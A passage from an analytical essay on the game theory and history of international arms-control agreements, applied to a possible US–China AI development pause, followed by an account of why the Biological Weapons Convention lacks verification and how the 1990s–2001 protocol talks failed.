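Month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost rather than estimating them. With the more extreme risks from his own simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout. The follower knows this, so the prospect of detection does not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

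Deterrence also gives limited protection, because a breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. Deterrence works only because cheating is a poor bet on average, so a government that misjudges the odds or likes to gamble might try it anyway. More monitoring would help, but by Gan's formula, even the most that the two countries would pay for leaves a breakout with a 51% chance of success at the start of the pause. A government that thinks a rival's successful breakout would be fatal is unlikely to accept those odds.

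Racing by both countries also remains an equilibrium after they have accepted the agreement and paid for the monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too. Monitoring has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where restraint is rational for a country that expects restraint from its rival. The dispute over which game describes AI therefore matters less to negotiators than it first appears. Even if AI is a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance is useless without verification, the two sides will still need to reassure each other once verification is in place.

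Gan also assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen level. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes that level, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack. He also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms, but real governments would have to decide how to respond to ambiguous evidence.

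### When proof of compliance is a threat

Gan measures the cost of monitoring in resources, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that money is seldom the obstacle to an agreement. They start from the premise that arms races waste wealth that both sides could keep by agreeing to limits. They find the usual explanation for why such agreements are rare, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in.

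Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. A deal between them must allow enough openness for monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible.

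Rivals can sometimes watch each other well enough with spies and satellites to agree on limits without inspections. If a limit needs inspections, whether they can agree depends on how much else the inspectors would learn. Small weapons that a country can build quickly, or that resemble civilian products, need more intrusive inspections. The risk of exposing unrelated secrets is greater in a secretive state and at sites where such secrets are kept.

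Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in yards that spies could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. A civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers, and trained conscripts could return to uniform, so limits on either would have required inspections inside each country, which Britain refused. Its Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

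Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a harsher example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the inspections that could have confirmed this. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That attributes a lot to one cause, since Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so any inspections would have had to be permanent.

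The Cold War cases show that the trade-off can change. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, a change that Coe and Vaynman attribute to the arrival of spy satellites. Mobile missiles could evade satellites, so the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. American negotiators also devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of other missiles.

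These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. The argument is strongest where documents show that officials worried about exposure, as the British documents do.

Gan acknowledges that his game leaves out this security risk. Raising the cost of monitoring in the game would not fully represent it, because monitoring there makes cheating less attractive and leaves everyone a little poorer but never gives either country a reason to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state may break the deal because of what it has learned. They also show that if inspections cost little and revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however fast a cheater could arm. The monitoring state would see a breakout at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Gan's model produces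 a deadline because he assumes that good monitoring is expensive. If AI inspections turn out to be cheap but reveal more than compliance, his deadline could be too early, and the agreement could still fail because one side refuses to admit inspectors.

Like battleships, large AI data centres are hard to hide, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect them to remain fairly easy to monitor. But, as with aircraft, permitted and forbidden uses can look alike. An observer outside a data centre cannot tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Inspectors would need to look at work that may include trade secrets or military projects, so any method of checking how the chips are used would have to reveal almost nothing else. A neutral inspectorate might help if both sides trusted it, but the infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq gives them a reason not to.

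### When power is about to shift

An agreement can fail even if neither side has secrets. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off by avoiding the damage. A commitment problem arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have a reason to break. Powell's main example is a weak state that expects to become strong. To avoid being attacked now, it promises its rival a generous share of future benefits. Once it is strong, it can demand better terms, and no court will stop it. The rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

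He states the condition for this exactly. Let B be the total value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising state and its rival could each secure by fighting, and let δ, a number below one, discount future gains. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures how much power the rising state gains from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus the two states save by not fighting. A settlement can survive a slow shift in power because the surplus is large enough to compensate the declining state. If the shift is larger than the surplus, the rising state has nothing it can credibly offer.

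In Powell's simplest case, a war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state would accept a rise in its rival's chance of winning from 40% to 60% but would fight to prevent a rise from 40% to 70%.

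Better information does not solve this problem and can lead to conflict. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. His theory also casts some doubt on whether the stag hunt fully explains failure. If both states know that mutual restraint is better for each, it is unclear why they would keep choosing the worse outcome.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is also a commitment problem, because the monitoring state cannot promise to ignore what its inspectors learn. In Gan's model, the visible gap between the countries stays the same while their capacity for a breakout grows, so the pause looks stable even as power shifts.

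For AI, the most dangerous shift in power would come if one country expected its lead to become overwhelming. It could promise to share the benefits and leave its rival alone, but the rival could not enforce that promise once the leader was so far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of a race for this reason. Even if inspectors confirmed every fact about the leader's programme, its promise would be no more believable.

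It is less clear what an attack would achieve. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the theory does not explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused it. If a country bombed its rival's data centres and the rival rebuilt them, the two would face the same shift in power a few years later. A joint pause avoids the destruction and, while it lasts, keeps the visible balance of power steady. But if both governments expect the leader to pull far ahead after the restart, the weaker one has a reason to abandon the pause early, so the original bargain should set the terms of the restart.

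## Why do agreements among many states tend to ask for little?

A negotiation among a hundred states can produce a weak treaty even if all of them would comply with it, because some want weaker terms than others and many would benefit more from staying out while the rest take on the obligations.

The political scientist Arild Underdal set out what is known as the law of the least ambitious programme in a 1980 study of fishing in the north-east Atlantic. It holds that if a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, and governments weigh the expected consequences and care only about their own gains, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, 2006).

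Suppose five states with equal catches negotiate a cut in fishing. They want cuts of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 5%, and each would rather have no treaty than cut by more than it wants.

| Votes needed | Largest cut that can pass | States willing to join | Fall in the total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| Two thirds (four) | 20% | 4 | 16% |
| Simple majority (three) | 30% | 3 | 18% |

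Majority voting produces a stronger text, but the outvoted states can stay out of the agreement. In the last column, we assume that these states go on fishing as before. If they also caught the fish that the members left in the sea, the advantage of voting would shrink or disappear.

States often avoid voting even where the rules allow it. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules states used in practice.

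They also show that unanimity doesn't always favour the weakest proposal. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could veto lifting them. The order of voting matters too. Two states might both prefer either a strong or a weak programme to nothing. If they vote on the weak one first, the state that wants the strong one can veto it, knowing that the other will then accept the strong one.

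In 1998, Underdal narrowed his law, adding that only pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The United States, for example, rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, but the protocol entered into force anyway.

### Why members leave a large group

The drawback of leaving out unwilling states is that they still benefit from the restraint of the others. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many states will join a treaty when they can benefit from it without joining. In one version of his model, he assumes that every member complies perfectly.

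Suppose there are 100 identical states. A state that holds back loses 10 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. If z states hold back, each of them gets 3z − 10 and each of the others gets 3z. A state that holds back alone gets −7, so none will. If all 100 held back, each would get 290.

States first decide whether to join. The members then choose together whether to hold back, and the outsiders choose separately and never do.

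| Members | Each member's payoff from restraint | A member's payoff if it leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | The members give up restraint |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Nobody leaves |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | Each member gains by leaving |
| 100 | 290 | 297 | Each member gains by leaving |

If one of four members leaves, the other three would get −1 each from restraint, so they give it up and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. If one of five leaves, the other four continue because they still get 2 each rather than nothing, and the leaver gets 12 instead of 5. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fifth member. Four is therefore the only size at which the treaty restrains anyone and no state wants to join or leave. In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, which is 10/3 here.

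The five members could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone left, but the remaining four would be worse off if they did. Barrett assumes that governments in this position would meet and agree to drop the threat. Even when he repeats the game indefinitely among states that value the future almost as much as the present, full cooperation with these numbers is possible among four states at most.

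Larger shared benefits make the stable group smaller:

| Benefit to every state when one holds back | Stable group | Gain to each state if all 100 hold back | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 91 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 11 | 90 | 11% |
| 3 | 4 | 290 | 4% |
| 6 | 2 | 590 | 2% |

When the benefit is 6 and the cost of holding back is 10, even two states gain by holding back together, so a third member can leave and the other two will still hold back. When the benefit is 0.11, the group needs 91 members to cover their costs, and each of the 91 knows that the treaty would end if it left. Nearly universal cooperation is therefore possible only when there is little to gain from it. This limit no longer applies once the benefit exceeds the cost, because each state then gains by holding back even if no others do. Barrett thinks industrial countries would have held back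 for this reason over ozone.

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) had already reached a similar conclusion from two other models. Barrett simplifies by treating states as identical, but *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites later work in which larger groups can be sustained when costs and benefits differ between states.

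Some treaties have almost every state as a member, but they may require only what governments would have done anyway. A text from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, raises that possibility for the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, which about 150 countries signed.

### Bargaining over terms that will last

In Barrett's model, states consider only one possible treaty, but real governments also have to agree on which version to adopt. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that prefer different deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each waits for the other to give way. Once one does, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a single breach ends cooperation for good.

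A deal is easier to enforce if both states care about the distant future, because a cheater then has more to lose. It is also easier to enforce if cheating is detected quickly and the terms are fairly equal, since the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. But caring about the future also makes states bargain harder. If the terms will last for decades, a state can gain much more from slightly better terms than it loses by waiting another year.

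If neither state gives way at once, the expected wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are what a state gets each year from its better and its worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, and c₁ and c₂ are both 5. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected wait for an agreement is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is 63%. At 1%, the expected wait is ten years, and the chance of agreement in the first year is below 10%.

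Fearon finds this kind of waiting in trade and arms talks. In the trade round that ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions just before the US negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that the United States was holding out for better terms, though he accepts that poor monitoring also hindered arms control in the 1950s.

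The record of negotiations probably makes enforcement look easier than it is. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, so they may never start talks, or may sign something vague for political reasons. Drezner (2000) found that enforcement, rather than bargaining, was the main difficulty in multilateral economic sanctions.

The result about waiting is also less general than the one about enforcement. Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and in some models where states can choose a compromise between two deals, they agree immediately. The result is also hard to test because nobody can observe how long governments expect an agreement to last. The United States and the Soviet Union gave their 1987 missile treaty an unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019 (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of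 Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

### Approval at home

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. A country's win-set is Putnam's term for the agreements that would win domestic approval. A deal is possible only if all the win-sets overlap, and each state that joins the talks adds another win-set that the treaty has to fit.

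Suppose a majority of the US Senate would accept cutting some weapon by up to 40%, and the other country's parliament insists on at least 20%. If a majority were enough, any cut between 20% and 40% could pass. But the US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If the 67th senator would accept at most 25%, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%, which suits the United States. If that senator would accept at most 15%, no deal is possible.

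A small win-set therefore helps a government bargain, unless it is too small. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a government with demanding legislators is also more likely to sign a deal it cannot deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection, so its partners may be reluctant to make concessions.

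The Senate's handling of the nuclear test-ban treaty shows how this happens. Bill Clinton signed the treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. According to the Arms Control Association, Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, held it up for almost two years because he wanted his committee to vote first on two unrelated sets of agreements. In October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and one answered "present" (Congressional Record, 1999). The vote mostly followed party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. Because the treaty cannot enter into force without the United States, 34 senators can prevent it from binding any state.

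The prospect of losing a ratification vote can also stop a treaty before the vote is held. Putnam quotes Jimmy Carter's complaint that "many treaties are never considered for ratification" because a third of the Senate can block them.

### What can produce a stronger treaty

In Barrett's model, the benefit of restraint grows steadily with each state that holds back. A known threshold for catastrophe changes the result. Suppose each state that holds back gives up 10, and every state loses 50 in a disaster unless at least 60 of the 100 hold back. In a group of exactly 60, a state that left would gain 10 but lose 50, so nobody leaves.

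This works only if governments know the threshold. If it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, each state that holds back reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to every state. This is Barrett's original game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 10, so only 21 states will stay and the disaster remains 79% likely. In a model where climate tipping points arrive at random, *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) likewise finds that the threat of tipping increases free-riding and shrinks the stable group.

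Trade penalties work even without a threshold. In the example with a benefit of 3, an outsider always loses 7 by joining a working treaty, so a penalty of more than 7 would bring in all 100 states. But the members also lose trade when they impose the penalty, and outsiders will ignore a threat that would hurt the members too much to carry out. Barrett credits trade sanctions with deterring free-riders in the Montreal Protocol on ozone. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal to certify states that meet safety standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

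Members can also pay other states to join. The four members would together gain 12 if a fifth state joined, so they could pay it the 7 it would lose and still gain 5. If all states are alike, though, each would rather be paid than pay, so this works better when some are richer or care more about the problem.

Who gets the money also matters. Britain was the least willing member in European talks on pollution from large combustion plants in the 1980s. Hovi and Sprinz report that the other governments compensated Britain's allies, which left Britain isolated, and it then made concessions. Putnam advises aiming such payments at undecided legislators. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaty through.

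### How far this applies to AI

Barrett's most pessimistic results apply only when the restraint of many states matters, and few states can build frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that building it already costs more than academic and open-source groups can afford. It estimates that training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and that another increase of the same size is possible by 2030.

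If only the United States and China matter, an agreement between them needs both to stay in. When one leaves, the other has no reason to hold back alone, so its threat to resume racing is believable. A larger danger then makes the agreement stronger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a state endangers itself by abandoning it. A state that leaves a group of 100 risks less, because it can count on the others to carry on.

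Two states in a race might both hold back without a treaty if each thought the danger to itself was great enough, as happens in some models of such races. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI that improves its own successors.

Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, recommends limiting key agreements to the countries that matter most. An AI agreement could start that way, with two states, but more states might come to matter. If cheaper computing or published research let others reach the frontier during a pause, they would benefit from the first two states' restraint without sharing it. If a single reckless developer could cause a global disaster, any one of these states could wreck the agreement by refusing to join.

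Underdal's law is also harder to escape when only a few states are involved. A hundred states can go ahead without one reluctant member, but an AI agreement needs both the United States and China, so the less willing of the two determines how much it can require. Donald Trump has said he worries that regulation would hamper innovation, which limits what any AI agreement can require, no matter how many other governments want more.

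Agreeing on the terms could be as hard as agreeing to limit AI at all, because a limit might also lock in which country leads. A short-term agreement lowers the stakes. Gan suggests that renewing a pause repeatedly could make agreement easier, since states that expect to keep dealing with each other have more reason to cooperate. But if Fearon's argument applies, two governments that expect the first terms to carry over into every renewal will probably fight over them as if they were permanent. They would settle sooner if both thought that each year without a deal was dangerous.

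The understandings between Washington and Beijing so far are political rather than legally binding, so none needed the Senate's approval. A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted. American negotiators could point to the difficulty of winning those votes to demand better terms, and Putnam thinks an entrenched dictatorship is less able to claim that pressure at home limits what it can concede. But because the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, Beijing has good reason to hold back concessions until the Senate has approved a new one.

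## Why does the ban on biological weapons have no means of checking compliance?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to abolish a whole class of weapons, and Kiribati became its 189th party in May 2025, according to Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*. It still has no inspectors and does not oblige its parties to declare what they hold. Governments decided in 1971 that they could do without such checks. They later tried to add some through a protocol, but those talks collapsed in 2001. The US Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1974, whereas it rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. It probably helped that the United States had already given up biological weapons and that the convention provided for no inspectors.

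### What the superpowers removed

Governments had discussed chemical and biological weapons together for decades until Britain presented a draft convention in Geneva in July 1969 that covered biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union resisted the split until 30 March 1971, when it introduced a similar draft. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* attributed the Soviet change of position partly to Moscow's expectation that the United States would soon ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of both kinds of weapon in war. American and Soviet diplomats then worked out a common text and submitted it as identical drafts on 5 August 1971.

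Article I prohibits developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins unless their type and amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A flask of anthrax can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme, so an inspector who found one would still have to determine its intended use.

Tucker writes in *Biological Weapons Breakdown* that the superpowers dropped all formal verification provisions when they reworked the British draft. The draft, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), contained less on verification than this suggests.

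| Subject | British draft, 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of biological weapons | Express ban | No express ban; the 1925 protocol continues to apply |
| Research aimed at producing weapons | Express ban | No mention of research; ban on development |
| Complaint of an attack | The UN Secretary-General investigates without delay | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
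| Complaint of secret production | The Security Council decides whether to investigate | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| Routine inspections | None | None |

Britain attached a resolution for the Security Council to adopt in advance. Any permanent member could have vetoed it, but once it had passed, the Secretary-General could have investigated an alleged attack without another vote. The plan did not include routine inspections. When a member of parliament asked whether investigators could act before anyone complained, the minister, Fred Mulley, found it "extremely difficult to see" how they could (Hansard, 1969). Two years later, the British government called the American and Soviet text the best available compromise and warned that reopening it could endanger the treaty (Hansard, 1971).

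Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, explained the American reasons to President Nixon in a confidential 1971 note, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He wrote that on-site verification "could not possibly be effective without also being extraordinarily intrusive", for the United States as well as the Soviet Union. All the agencies involved therefore considered a complaints procedure the only attainable system, and good enough for weapons of doubtful usefulness. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, in which the openness needed to catch a cheater would expose too much else. Nixon had also renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States already followed.

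*The Biological Weapons Convention* (Goldblat, 1997) gives a similar explanation for the negotiators as a group. Biological weapons were unpredictable and had little value in combat, so a cheater would gain little and a ban without verification seemed safe. But Goldblat also says the convention was meant less to address an immediate danger than to stop future science from making these weapons attractive. If so, the negotiators relied on an assumption they expected science to overturn, and they included no checks for when cheating would become worthwhile.

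Under Article VI, a party that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, supplying all the evidence it has. Few states can gather such evidence, and a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Goldblat reports that the negotiators did not accept a suggestion that the permanent members give up their veto over investigations. The General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to 0, but France abstained, partly because it found the controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the convention a "sham", according to the U.S. State Department's narrative history.

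### Violations and false alarms

The Soviet Union joined the convention, told the other parties that it had no biological weapons, and secretly ran a large weapons programme. In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, near one of the programme's facilities. In March 1980, the United States accused the Soviet Union of releasing the spores, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The two governments discussed the outbreak and groups of scientists examined the Soviet explanation, but Russia did not admit breaching the convention until 1992.

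The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. Britain's 1969 draft would not have solved this problem, because it let the Secretary-General act alone only when a state said it had been attacked with biological weapons. In 1982, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate such attacks, which restored the power Britain had wanted, but outside the treaty. Secret production remained a matter for the Security Council.

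An innocent state also has no good way to clear itself. As Goldblat points out, the Biological Weapons Convention offers no impartial body to which an accused state can turn. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of helping to spread toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, where witnesses described a yellow material falling from aircraft. Scientists later found that the material was largely bee excrement, and several laboratories failed to confirm the early tests for toxins.

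In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order (Wampler, 2001, *The September 11th Sourcebooks*). Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme, because Soviet officials came to suspect that the United States had never really given up its own.

To reduce this mistrust, the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations about high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and other relevant matters, and they extended the exchange in 1991. The commitment was political rather than legal, and Tucker reports that only a minority of the parties submitted declarations regularly. Rissanen (2002) reports in *Left in Limbo* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan was still drawing attention to the low number of declarations in 2001. Because so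 many governments sent nothing, a missing declaration gave little reason for suspicion.

### The mandate of 1994

By 1991 several governments wanted legally binding checks. The administration of George H. W. Bush opposed them because many biological facilities have both peaceful and hostile uses, and inspectors would struggle to tell these apart. It also argued that inspections would miss secret programmes and create false confidence, while exposing American laboratories and companies to spying. Under pressure from its European allies, it agreed only to let government experts study which verification measures might be technically possible, in a process known as VEREX.

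The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation in the talks that followed, calls their results vague and inconclusive in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). Tucker emphasises their conclusion that some combinations of measures "would", rather than "might", strengthen the convention. These descriptions are compatible, since a measure can strengthen a treaty without proving that anyone is complying. The change of government in Washington probably mattered more than the study. Bill Clinton's administration also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, but thought greater openness might deter violations.

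A special conference in September 1994 created a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, to consider measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible verification measures", and to draft proposals for a legally binding text (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). To get consensus, the conference had to include something each side wanted. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance and better declarations. Russia demanded work on "definitions of terms and objective criteria" as a condition of supporting the talks. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries that negotiated alongside China, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, in which the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology.

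The group began work in January 1995, with about 55 states taking part. After two years of preliminary discussion, it started to negotiate from a rolling text in 1997, working by consensus.

### How the draft grew weaker

At one of the group's first sessions in 1995, Russia proposed definitions for more than a dozen terms in the convention, including "biological agent" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted threshold quantities for each pathogen and toxin. A facility would count as compliant if it held less than the threshold and come under suspicion if it held more.

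Ward calls such thresholds legal "safe harbors", because a state could carry out hostile work below them without fear of challenge. Suppose the threshold for anthrax were 100 grams and a military laboratory kept 90 grams to fill a sprayer. The laboratory would be violating Article I, which prohibits any quantity without a peaceful justification, but under the Russian proposal the other parties would have to presume it innocent. The threshold would also do little to restrain a violator, because a small starter culture can grow into enough for a weapon within days. Russia also wanted to treat the list of agents that the group was compiling for declarations as a complete list of threats. A state could then have argued that a new or modified pathogen was not covered.

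Ward suspects, based on Russia's proposals and its past, that it wanted to protect a continuing weapons programme. The United States was officially raising concerns about Russian compliance at the time. But wanting clearer terms was not suspicious in itself, since Goldblat, an independent arms control expert, also thought that negotiators would eventually have to define the prohibited items and set criteria for judging compliance. A threshold could have given states a reason to question large stocks, but treating small stocks as proof of compliance was damaging.

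Russia's proposals on investigations would have protected a violator more directly. It first proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could order a challenge investigation, an inspection that one state requests because it suspects another. It later proposed a long review by experts and an advisory body of member states, and a ban on evidence from defectors. It also opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. These restrictions would have excluded much of the evidence about Sverdlovsk, which came from an outbreak and from defectors. When the American delegation raised this, the Russian delegation repeated the story about contaminated meat, although President Boris Yeltsin had abandoned it in 1992.

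Other states also wanted to limit investigations. China joined Russia in trying to exclude investigations of outbreaks. Iran, Pakistan, China and India wanted to require consultations before any challenge investigation, which would have given a violator time to remove evidence. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds.

The dispute over exports grew out of two promises in the convention. In Article III, parties promise not to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and in Article X, they promise to trade for peaceful purposes. Industrialised countries carry out Article III partly through an informal forum called the Australia Group. They founded it in 1985, after chemical weapons were used in the Iran-Iraq war, and extended it to biological materials in 1990. Its members restrict sales of sensitive items to countries they suspect of seeking weapons.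 Many developing countries consider this discriminatory, because the restrictions fall mostly on them and they have no say in the rules.

Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to replace these controls with common rules. Under their proposal, an exporter would have to grant a licence once the buyer's government gave assurances of peaceful use. If the exporter still refused and consultations failed, the buyer could appeal to a panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would be binding. According to Ward, the exporter could win only by showing that the buyer was violating the convention, which would probably require revealing secret intelligence and how it was obtained. The proposal would also have abolished the Australia Group.

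These countries had a real grievance, because a state wrongly suspected of seeking weapons could lose access to fermenters or vaccines and had nobody to appeal to. But their remedy put the whole burden of proof on the exporter, and the negotiations were being held because proof was hard to get. The Non-Aligned Movement also wanted rich countries to be legally obliged to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants. In 1999 it proposed that any technical assistance visits requested beyond the planned number should replace random visits to declared facilities, which would have left no random visits in a year with enough requests.

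American demands weakened the routine checks. Tucker reports that the United States insisted on keeping the word "verification" out of the negotiations, even though the mandate uses it. The protocol would instead help governments notice discrepancies and ask about them. The dispute extended to the purpose of random visits. The European Union wanted to use them to check whether declarations were accurate, but the United States accepted them only as a way to increase openness. The United States also sought to protect its biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described, and the trade secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. According to Ward, officials in Washington argued from 1995 to 2000 about how strong a protocol they wanted, and the Western governments never agreed on one plan.

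### Tóth's text and the American rejection

By the spring of 2001 the rolling text was 343 pages long and full of brackets marking disputed passages. The group was supposed to finish before a review conference in November. On 30 March its chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a composite text that replaced the disputed passages with compromises. It was 218 pages long, according to *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), a report by the State Department's International Information Programs.

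Tucker's *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* lists the main measures proposed for checking compliance. States would have to declare the facilities that could most easily be converted to making weapons. Other parties could ask about unclear declarations, if necessary through a visit, and inspectors would visit some declared sites at random. A state that suspected another of making or using biological weapons could request a challenge investigation. Tucker considers the rules on routine visits and biodefence declarations weak, but those on investigations surprisingly robust.

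Tóth had given Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement little of what they wanted. His definitions only repeated Article I, though he mentioned thresholds, and he kept export controls. On 4 May a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran listed wide remaining differences over definitions, visits, investigations, exports and other subjects. The group called for talks to resume from the rolling text, which would have brought back all the brackets around disputed wording.

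The mood seemed better when the group met again on 23 July. Brazil spoke for 35 countries that were willing to conclude the talks on the basis of Tóth's text, and Iran, Cuba and India also said that they could work with it. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, count more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states as supporters. These states were willing to negotiate from the text, but Jez Littlewood, who worked for the secretariat of the talks and later wrote a book about them, found that no delegation endorsed all of it. According to Tucker's summary of the book, 28 states asked for 87 changes, some of them contradictory, and threatened to block consensus if they did not get them.

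On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the text "even with changes". The new George W. Bush administration had found 37 problems with it, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Mahley also rejected the whole approach, which borrowed from the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to biological weapons, and they opened, closed and moved too often for anyone to keep a complete list. States would therefore declare only some of their facilities, and inspectors would visit a random few of those.

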